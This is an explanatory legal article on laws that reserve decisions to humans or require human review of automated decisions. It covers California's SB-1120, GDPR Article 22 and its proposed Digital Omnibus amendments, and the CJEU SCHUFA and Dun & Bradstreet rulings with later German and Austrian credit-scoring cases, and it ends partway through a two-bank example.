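# Laws that reserve decisions to human judgment or require human review of automated decisions

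## What it means for a law to keep a decision for a human

Some laws allow only a human to make certain decisions. Others let software decide but give the person affected a way to get a human involved, or require only that someone monitor the software. Legislators have written such rules for courts, welfare offices, banks and health insurers, and the idea is about fifty years old.

A health insurer in California might use an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself) to process doctors' requests for treatment. The agent approves one request for a scan because the patient's records meet the insurer's clinical criteria. The next request is for the same scan, but the records do not seem to support it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity,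 the insurer's test of whether a treatment is clinically justified and so covered. The agent therefore has to stop, because only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, can refuse the scan. The agent can approve requests because the law does not list approval among the forbidden acts, although no clause expressly permits it.

### Four kinds of rule

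Refusing the scan is a reserved decision, which means that the law allows only a human to make it, in this case a licensed clinician. The agent may assemble the file and set out the evidence, but unless a clinician makes the decision, the refusal is unlawful even if it is medically sound.

A ban on solely automated decisions is looser than a law that names the person who must decide, because it requires only that some person be involved. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a ban does not cover a business's decision if there is meaningful human involvement, which means that someone with the authority, competence, time and information to change the outcome takes part before the decision is made.

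Under a right to human review, a machine may make the decision, and the person affected can afterwards ask a human to review it. The GDPR also provides for this. Its safeguards for the automated decisions it permits include rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's own view and to contest the outcome (Edwards and Veale, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, 2018).

A duty of human oversight applies more to the system as a whole than to each case. Someone must monitor how the system performs and be able to intervene, and can do so without reviewing most cases. In 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, it called human oversight "strictly necessary" for limiting risks to safety and fundamental rights.

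Real policies combine these kinds of rules. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Twelve of the 20 also give people a right to human intervention afterwards. For high-impact decisions, Canada's directive for federal agencies requires both points of human intervention during the process and a human who makes the final decision.

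If a law reserves a decision to a human, a business that lets software make that decision breaks the law, even if it has an excellent appeals process. The business has more freedom under a law that only gives people a right to review, because its software may decide any number of cases before anyone complains.

### Before the decision or after it

Almost every automated decision involves a human, if only the person who wrote the program. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) therefore argues that claims to a human decision are claims about when a human becomes involved.

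Timing matters in practice because review after a decision depends on the affected person asking for it. Green points out that many people have neither the knowledge nor the means to do so, and that a remedy can come too late to prevent the harm. In West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), Senator Josh Becker, the main author of the California law, cited Kaiser Family Foundation data showing that health insurers across the United States denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. These figures include denials made without software, and they don't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. But they suggest that a safeguard that depends on a complaint will reach very few people.

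Human involvement before a decision, by contrast, covers everyone. That takes a lot of staff time, so a business under pressure will be tempted to reduce it until an employee is just clicking "confirm" on a screen.

### Express and implied reservations

The California rule is an express reservation. The statute explicitly bars the machine from deciding and provides that a determination of medical necessity "shall be made only by" a clinician, so it takes little interpretation to see that only a human may refuse the scan.

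An implied reservation is one that lawyers infer from wording that does not mention machines. For example, subdivision (e) of the same California section provides that "no individual" other than a competent licensed professional may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. The better reading is that this rule bars an unlicensed program from refusing care, just as it bars an unlicensed clerk, but an insurer could argue that software is not an individual and so the clause does not apply. The express bar elsewhere in the section makes it unnecessary to resolve that argument.

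Often a law does not expressly bar automation, and any reservation for a human is only implied. Huq gives two American examples from criminal law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that, as a matter of due process, a computed risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq takes this to rule out full automation and require a human judge. His other example is the right to trial by jury. Courts have mainly used it to stop judges from finding facts that belong to the jury, and Huq reasons that a right that excludes a judge must also exclude a machine. This is a scholar's inference, not a court ruling. Implied reservations may bind as firmly as express ones, but their extent is often uncertain until a court rules, and searching statutes for "automated" or "artificial intelligence" will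 not find them.

### Whose duty it is

These duties fall mostly on the deployer, the business or public body that uses the system to decide about people. The wording can obscure this. In California's statute, the software is the subject of "shall not deny", but the health plan must ensure compliance and faces the penalties. The California Legislature extended the duty to plans that contract with, or work through, another party that runs the tool. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that when an AI system makes decisions, an organisation has first decided to use it for that task.

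The question of when to stop for a human hardly arises for a simple scoring tool, because the tool only produces a number and the deployer has settled in advance who receives it and what happens next. An agent reads the request, looks up the records, applies the criteria, writes the letter and, if it has access to the outgoing mail, sends it. Somewhere in that sequence preparation turns into decision, and there may be no human present when it does. If an insurer's agent sends a refusal that the law reserves to a human, the insurer has broken the law. The deployer can only meet its duty if the agent stops before that point, either because somebody has built the stop into the system or because the agent recognises that it must stop.

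Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, asked whether an "intelligent agent" that responds to data with no human involved makes a "decision" in the legal sense. He thought the better answer was yes, though one could object that a decision is a mental act. His reasons were partly that the software's logical steps resemble human reasoning closely enough, and partly that one can treat the person responsible for the programming as the decision-maker. He also distinguished a decision from the advice or planning that leads up to it: a decision, whatever it is called, has some binding effect on whoever makes it, so that they are likely to act on it. By that test, a draft refusal that waits for a clinician's judgment is still advice, while a "recommendation" that goes out automatically at midnight unless somebody objects looks much more like a decision.

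### Reasons for such rules, and the case against them

Lawmakers and scholars defend these rules on several grounds, which do not stand or fall together.

One reason to keep a decision for a human is respect for the person being judged. When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, it feared that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" alone and deprive them of any influence on the outcome. Bygrave sees a concern for human dignity in this fear, and suggests that being judged by a machine may, in some circumstances, be insulting enough in itself to count as a significant effect. This reason does not depend on accuracy, since a correct automated refusal could be as disrespectful as a mistaken one.

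A second reason is that people's circumstances differ in ways that data fail to capture. Becker, in a statement quoted in Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI in Insurance*, said that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient’s unique medical history or needs". Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely on what can be counted and leave out what cannot, which changes the nature of the decision itself. For example, the family screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, but a social worker deciding whether to investigate a family has more than that to consider.

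Another reason to keep a decision for a human is accountability. The French legislators who wrote the earliest of these rules feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" (translated in Djeffal (2020), *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). California requires a written denial to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. Green suspects that human oversight can instead weaken accountability, because vendors and agencies can shift the blame for a bad system to the employee who was supposed to be watching it.

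The most familiar reason to keep a decision for a human is to correct errors. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Her situation improved only when one conscientious person looked into the result. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly adds that software can hide bias behind "mathematical neutrality", so an error may go unrecognized without human oversight.

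One objection to reserving decisions for humans is that a human may be slower than the machine, less consistent, and no more accurate. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it returned to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq examines four possible foundations for a right to a human decision: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports such a right in general. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

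Huq is sceptical of individual appeals too. In an essay for the magazine Psyche, he imagines an automated grading system whose low marks are correct. If mainly wealthy parents complain, and human reviewers give way to them, the appeals will add errors. He would rather have reviewers look at how the tool performs across all its cases and improve it.

His argument is strongest where software makes a great many predictions that people can check later. He concedes that machines should not make decisions that call for ethical judgment, or decisions where nothing measurable stands for the quality being judged. Medical necessity seems hard to classify, since it is partly a forecast of benefit and partly a judgment about one patient. The objection does not defeat the reason based on respect for the person, but it may defeat the one based on error correction, which depends on people noticing the machine's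 mistakes. Most of the research that Green reviews finds that they do so unreliably. Even Solove and Matsumi, who doubt that algorithms are ready for the moral side of such decisions, accept that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

### From France in 1978 to the 1995 directive

The French rule came out of a scandal in early 1974, when the press and the public reacted sharply to official computing plans. Among them was SAFARI, a project to link all public records through a single identifier for each person. An official study of the dangers, the *Rapport Tricot*, followed in 1975, and then a bill. According to Djeffal, the government's 1976 draft barred fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private bodies. Legislators were still mostly worried about future automated decisions, though they had noticed "crime coefficients"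 in the United States. They also admitted that human decisions are fallible.

The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), sets a stricter rule for courts than for administrative and private bodies. No court decision that involves assessing human conduct may rest on automated processing that gives a profile of the person or their personality, so judges may not use such a profile even as an aid. Administrative and private decisions that involve assessing human conduct may draw on this processing, but not as their only basis. Another article gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are held against them.

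Few countries copied this rule before the EU adopted a modified version in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The Commission first proposed a general prohibition, as in French law. The European Parliament added exceptions, and the Council structured the final text as a right with exceptions that applied only if the person's legitimate interests were protected. Article 15, sometimes called the Kafka provision (Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2015), required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. According to Bygrave, the right applied only if four conditions were met: there was a decision, it had legal or otherwise significant effects on the person, it was based solely on automated processing, and the data were used to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance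 at work.

This requirement was weaker than it sounds, because a state could comply by letting people object. If nobody objected, the automated decision could go ahead. Someone who objected successfully got only a critical review of the criteria behind the decision, and those criteria might not change.

The word "solely" was also hard to interpret. Read strictly, it would have meant the article applied to no decisions, since humans write all programs. Bygrave proposed asking whether any person had actively exercised real influence on the outcome. Under this test, a decision is still solely automated if an official signs what the computer produced without assessing it. The word remains in the GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018.

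## GDPR Article 22: the EU rule on solely automated decisions

The GDPR kept the word "solely" from the 1995 rule but changed the rule's legal force and scope. The 1995 rule was part of a directive, which each member state had to turn into national law, while the GDPR is a regulation that directly binds businesses and public bodies across the EU. Article 22 also drops one of the four conditions that Bygrave found in the old rule, the requirement that the processing evaluate some personal aspect such as creditworthiness. The new article covers profiling (using software to evaluate or predict things about a person) as well as other solely automated decisions, so it can apply to a speeding fine that a camera and a computer issue without profiling the driver.

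The duties fall on the "controller", the GDPR's word for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For these decisions, the controller is nearly always the deployer. A controller that breaks the rule can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which decisions the article covers

Article 22 does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. As under Bygrave's test, it does not matter what the action is called. A platform whose software suspends a seller has made a decision, even if the platform calls the suspension a "security status" in its terms. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted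 "decision" broadly enough to include some credit scores.

The wording of Article 22 also covers favourable decisions. Approving a loan, for example, creates a contract, which is a legal effect. California's rule on medical necessity, by contrast, allows software to approve a scan but not to refuse it. The difference is smaller in practice, because people who get what they asked for have nothing to contest.

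Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person took part in that particular decision. If an employer's software rejects nine in ten job applications and a recruiter reads the rest, the software's rejections are solely automated because the recruiter had no part in them, however carefully she reads the others.

The decision must also have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect the person. The main guidance on this is WP251, the guidelines on automated decisions that the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, finalised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the group that year, has endorsed them. Their examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing entry to a country. For other effects, the regulators consider how much the decision changes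 someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the impact lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions on credit, jobs, health services and university places can all qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, although the regulators accept that it might when an advertiser exploits a known weakness, for instance by repeatedly offering high-interest loans to someone already in financial difficulty.

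### The exceptions and what a controller owes in return

A controller may leave a covered decision to software alone in three situations. One is when doing so is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. WP251 interprets "necessary" strictly, so the exception does not apply if the controller could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. It accepts that volume can make human involvement impractical. For example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may have to filter out the irrelevant ones by machine. Lenders have a weaker case for necessity, because banks granted and refused loans long before they had computers.

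EU or national law may also authorise automated decisions, as long as that law contains safeguards. Germany has used this option for insurers in section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act. Unlike Article 22, section 37 distinguishes between approval and refusal. An insurer may decide a claim automatically if it grants the claim. It may also apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment automatically, but if it then pays less than the full amount, the customer can have a human step in.

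The remaining exception applies when the person explicitly consents to the automated decision. Consent must be freely given, and it is not if refusing means going without the service. A bank that offers loans only through its automated system will struggle to rely on this exception. An employer usually will too, since few job applicants feel able to object.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still state their view, challenge the outcome, and insist that a human step in. According to WP251, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies.

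It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22 itself does not. The Court of Justice largely filled that gap in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the GDPR's separate right of access entitles people to an understandable explanation of how the software actually used their data to reach its result.

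Article 22 sets a stricter limit for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. A contract with the person is not sufficient grounds. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly also count as sensitive.

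### Prohibition or right to object

For several years lawyers disagreed about the opening words of Article 22, which give people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. Some read them as allowing a controller to automate these decisions until somebody objects, and others as prohibiting the controller from doing so unless an exception applies, even if nobody objects.

Luca Tosoni made a respectable case for the first reading, that Article 22 creates a right rather than a prohibition, in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* in 2021. The article uses the language of rights and sits in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object to processing. On the day they adopted the GDPR, the EU's legislators also adopted a directive on police data that requires member states to make solely automated decisions "prohibited" unless a law authorises them.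 This suggests that they would have used similar wording in Article 22 if they had wanted a prohibition.

The structure of the article points the other way, and to my mind that should carry more weight than its heading or its neighbours.

 

If Article 22 applied only when a person objected, the consent exception would have almost no purpose, because anyone who had not objected would already be lawfully subject to the decision. People outside the exceptions who did not know to object would also have less protection than people who had consented, because the safeguards apply to decisions made under an exception.

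In WP251, the regulators interpreted Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person takes any action. Guidelines do not bind courts, so the question stayed open until December 2023, when the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that the article lays down a prohibition in principle and that individuals do not have to invoke it. A deployer therefore breaches the article each time it makes an unlawful decision, even if the person affected never objects.

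### How much a human has to do

The ban covers only decisions made without human involvement, but under WP251 a controller cannot avoid it by "fabricating" that involvement. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result does not count. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also expect the controller to record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing).

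The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach on 4 April 2023, in three linked judgments involving the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers, most of them from Britain, had sued in the Netherlands because the companies ran their European data processing through Dutch entities. A British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them.

In one of the cases, Uber had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its software only detected signs of possible fraud, and that staff on a specialist risk team then investigated. Two of them had to agree before the company closed an account, it said. A lower court had accepted this in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

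The Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and the drivers had not been able to give them their side in a conversation before losing their accounts. Losing access to the app meant losing income, so there was little doubt that the effect was significant.

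Uber lost because it could not prove what its reviewers contributed. It lacked evidence that they understood the cases and could have decided them differently. The court did not find that Uber's staff never looked at anything, nor did it require every company to interview people before acting against them. The ruling is useful to other deployers because Uber lost despite having a better procedure on paper than many companies do. It had named teams and a second signature, but a second signature adds very little if both employees are relying on the same output from the same software.

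In the Ola case, the lower court had found that no human intervened before Ola's system classed some rides as invalid and deducted money from the driver's earnings. The appeal judges left that finding in place. Across the three judgments, they also treated several other processes as automated decisions because they affected what drivers earned, including allocating rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. They ordered the companies to explain how these processes worked and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason for refusing to explain them at all.

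These judgments come from one national appeal court and do not bind courts in other member states. They agree closely with WP251 and with Bygrave's much earlier suggestion that a decision is still solely automated if a person signs it without assessing it.

### A refused loan in Munich

At ten in the evening, a woman in Munich applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website to buy a used car. She uploads her payslips and lets the bank read her account transactions, and the bank rejects her application within a minute.

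The refusal is a decision, since it ends her application. It also affects her significantly enough, because recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. (If she had applied on behalf of a limited company, the article would probably not have helped, because the GDPR protects people and not companies.)

Whether the decision was solely automated depends on how much influence the bank's staff had on it. If nobody saw the file, it clearly was. It was also solely automated if a clerk just released the refusals the next morning, two hundred at a time, because the clerk had no influence on any of them. It was not solely automated if a credit officer opened the file, saw that the software had treated a gap between two jobs as a loss of income, and was free to approve the loan anyway. The officer could still refuse the loan, provided that the refusal was her own judgment.

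If no one reviewed the decision, the bank needs an exception to Article 22. It will probably first argue that automating the decision was necessary for the contract. That will be difficult to show if employees at its branches in the same city decide loans of this size every day. The bank could argue that it receives too many online applications for employees to decide them all. A court would want figures, and might reply that the bank could have employees review only the refusals.

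No German law helps the bank much. Lenders have to check whether a borrower can repay, but that duty does not authorize them to leave the decision to software, and section 37 of the Data Protection Act is about insurance. The bank's remaining option is consent. It has a good case if the website offered her a choice between an instant automated answer and an answer from an employee within two days, on the same terms, and she expressly chose the instant one. A sentence in the general terms and conditions would not be enough.

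If the consent is valid, she can call the bank and ask for a person to review the decision. She explains that the gap was parental leave and sends a letter from her employer. The employee who reviews her case must consider the letter and have the authority to grant the loan. If he can only run the application again, she has not had meaningful human intervention.

Her payslips and account transactions may also reveal sensitive data. German payslips show church tax, which reveals whether someone belongs to a church that levies it, and transactions may show payments to a clinic or a trade union. If the software uses any of this, the bank needs her explicit consent to that use of sensitive data as well as her consent to the automated decision. The simplest solution is for the bank to remove such entries before the software processes them, though this is difficult with free-text payment references.

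If no exception applies, the bank's refusal was unlawful from the start, and a later review does not make it lawful. She can complain to the Bavarian data protection authority or go to court, but the bank may still refuse her the loan after a proper human decision.

The borrower also has newer rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness check involves automated processing, she has the right to an explanation, to state her view and to ask for a review of the decision. These rights apply even though the credit officer's careful review took the bank outside Article 22.

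### The attempt to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data and digital laws. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, kept this wording in its first compromise draft in February 2026. The new wording replaces the article's opening right with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The exception for contracts would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

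The addition to the contract exception probably matters more than dropping the language of rights. "May, only where" is still a prohibition with exceptions, and is arguably clearer about it than the present text. The addition would reverse the regulators' strict reading of necessity. An accompanying recital kept one limit, which is that if several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one. The bank in Munich would largely escape its difficulty over necessity, because it would have to compare its program only with other programs and not with a credit officer.

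The Commission said the change was meant to provide legal certainty, and it has some merit. If automation counts as necessary only when a human could not have made the decision, lenders can almost never use the contract exception. They then have an incentive to have a clerk click "confirm" and argue that Article 22 does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the borrower also loses the article's safeguards. A bank that could openly rely on the exception would at least have to provide human intervention on request. Trade associations made a broader case for the package. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* said that overlapping and contradictory digital rules add needless costs and slow innovation, and warned governments against weakening the proposal.

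EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that the change could make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services, and reduce human intervention to a formality. EDRi seems right about the direction of the change. The law now expects a human to be involved in most such decisions before they take effect, for everyone. Under the Commission's wording, many people would get human involvement only if they asked for it, which few people do.

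The EU's data protection regulators gave a joint opinion on the whole package in February 2026. Their best-known objection was to a different clause, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. That clause also mattered for Article 22. The definition determines whether the GDPR applies at all (EDRi, 2026), so Article 22 does not protect people whose data fall outside the definition.

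The governments' first draft appeared to remove the proposed change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. In April the article came back in a different form. The presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings, said in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its version "preserves the structure of the prohibition" and the rights-based character of the current text, as several governments had demanded. The compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), accordingly restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

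The Council of the EU removed the looser test of necessity from the article but kept it in a recital. Recital 38 of its draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still provides that a controller may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could have made it. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret words such as "necessary", which this one addresses. The bank in Munich might therefore gain almost as much from the Council's draft as from the Commission's original.

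Otherwise, the June draft mostly fixed drafting problems. The Commission had merged the article's first two paragraphs without updating the safeguards, which now cited the wrong paragraph for the exceptions. The governments replaced and renumbered the whole article, keeping the safeguards and the limit on sensitive data. They also proposed to exempt some small businesses from telling customers how they use personal data, but not any that make decisions of the kind Article 22 covers.

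The governments were due to agree their position at the end of June. Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council of the EU announced an agreement on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

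The agreed text is document ST 14756/26. It is the version to use for the governments' exact wording on Article 22, because they negotiated for four months after the June draft. Public argument about the agreement has centred on other clauses. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* highlights the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb attacked the clause on using personal data for AI.

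The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, including its wording for Article 22, and the governments cannot start negotiating with it until it does. Rudl expected Parliament to have a position in February 2027. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages by the end of the year, and this package will miss that date. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced the article in its own law.

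## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score is already the decision

Article 22 is easiest to apply when the same company runs the software and turns the customer away, as the Munich bank did. But lenders often buy the most important number in the file, the credit score, from another company. The seller can then say it only calculated the score, and the lender can say it only read the result, so the borrower may find that neither admits to making the decision.

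### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its score is an estimate of how likely a person is to do something in the future, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it by placing the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group has behaved.

The claimant in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU judgment known as SCHUFA, was a woman identified only as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

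The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she took the case to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The judges doubted SCHUFA's argument because they thought the score normally determines whether a lender will contract with someone and on what terms. They asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that it is.

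### How the Court got there

The Court first held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. To assess its effect on the borrower, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer with too low a score "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that a score with such a "determining role" in lending is itself a decision that significantly affects the person.

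The Court applied the word "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation, not to the bank's refusal. This matters because a bank employee made the final refusal and relied heavily on the score, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. An employee who acts after the calculation cannot make it less automated, and can take it outside Article 22 only by giving other factors enough weight that the score no longer determines the outcome.

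The Court's main reason was that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, letting companies avoid the article by dividing the work between them. The article's exceptions and safeguards would not apply to SCHUFA, and OQ could not demand an explanation from it, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have made one, but it could not explain the score, since a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

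This argument is more persuasive than the one about the word "decision". Bygrave had distinguished a decision from the advice preceding it by whether it binds the person or body that makes it, and SCHUFA only sends its scores to others. The Court instead looked at how the recipient behaves. The same score can therefore be a decision at one bank and information at another, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it.

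When a score counts as a decision, the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Germany had a statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it met this requirement because it regulated how scores were used, not how they were produced. The Court of Justice left that question to them. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey written about two years after the ruling, reported that the German legislature was working on a new exception for scoring.

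### What the agency has to explain

The next case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency's only explanation had been that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to CK suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly have been the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

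The Court of Justice agreed that CK was owed an explanation. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far the result would have changed with different data. If the result Dun & Bradstreet had given CK differed from the one the operator had used, it would also have to explain why.

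An agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court held that the GDPR rules out a law like Austria's, which generally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret.

SCHUFA has since introduced a score that is easier to explain in this way. According to PwC Legal, consumers with no record of payment problems receive 264 of a possible 999 points for that criterion, while those who settled a debt a year ago receive 135. Someone in the second group can see that the old debt lowered her score by 129 points, but not whether those points would have got her the loan, because the bank sets the cut-off.

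### Proving that the score decided

The Court of Justice took it as given that the bank drew strongly on the score, because the Wiesbaden court had assumed this in its question. Later claimants have had to prove such reliance, and most of the litigation since has been about what they must show.

Some German regional courts made it fairly easy to establish that a score had decisive influence. PayTechLaw reports that in 2024 the court in Leipzig accepted an abstract risk of such influence as enough. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumed decisive influence whenever a business pays for the score, and left it to SCHUFA to prove otherwise. The claimant there had evidence of particular loan refusals, some of which mentioned the score, and the court awarded €3,000 in damages. SCHUFA said it would appeal both judgments.

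Higher courts have been stricter. OLG Nürnberg accepted the SCHUFA test but held that it is not met when a score merely might have influenced the decision (*Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025). OLG München (2025) required claimants to show that a decision in their own case rested solely or decisively on the score. According to PayTechLaw, higher courts have also pointed to German lending law, which requires banks to consider income and assets as well.

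OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) went furthest, holding that people can object to automated scoring under Article 22 only if the score takes legal effect directly, without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility. This fits the SCHUFA ruling if "stepping in" means that someone at the bank really weighs the application, but not if a formal decision by the bank is enough, because the bank formally made the decision in OQ's case too.

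Austria's highest administrative court narrowed the test. A mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. It ran such checks when deciding whether to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad result could lead to an automatic refusal. A lower court found this enough to meet the test. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that judgment in June because nobody had established that the company made any particular decision about the man, let alone that the score led to it. Even a refusal might not have been due to that score, since the company could also use an agency within its own group.

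It seems right to require an actual decision, because Article 22 protects people from decisions, not from having their scores looked up. Requiring claimants to prove how much the score influenced the decision is harder to defend. A refused applicant rarely knows how the bank used her score, and she may be asking for an explanation to find out. Making her prove the score's influence before she can get one reopens much of the gap the Court of Justice meant to close. The Bayreuth presumption handles this better, because SCHUFA, unlike an applicant, can ask its customers how they use its scores.

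In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled for a borrower and ordered SCHUFA to give an individual explanation. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a bank declined the borrower's application for a €5,000 loan after SCHUFA sent it a score of 85.96%. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, but the bank classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk". The borrower's evidence was unusually good, because the score was made for one named bank and that bank had labelled it, so the link to the refusal was fairly plain.

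Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the issue on 21 October 2026, and four cases now have to be heard again in Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). SCHUFA had already given the claimants tables of their scores, their estimated likelihood of paying and the types of data it had used. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, explains that they wanted to know the method behind the scores. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, writes that the right to more information depends on whether a business bases its decision about a contract decisively on the score. Commentators disagree about who gained. Schebitz sees higher hurdles for consumers, while Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reports that SCHUFA need not disclose more for now but that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

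The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of German consumer organisations, wants legislators to specify that scores are in principle decisive for the businesses that use them. Applicants would then not have to prove that a score was decisive, but the law would treat careful lenders the same as careless ones.

### Two banks and a low score

Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to each of two banks, and a loan officer looks at every application. Bank A refuses 98 and Bank B refuses 60.

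Bank A looks much like the banks in the SCHUFA case, where a low score led to refusal almost every time. A court would probably treat the score as the decision unless the bank could show that its officers had other reasons for refusing. Whether the officers also refuse some people with high scores makes little difference, because the Court of Justice considered only what happens after a low score.

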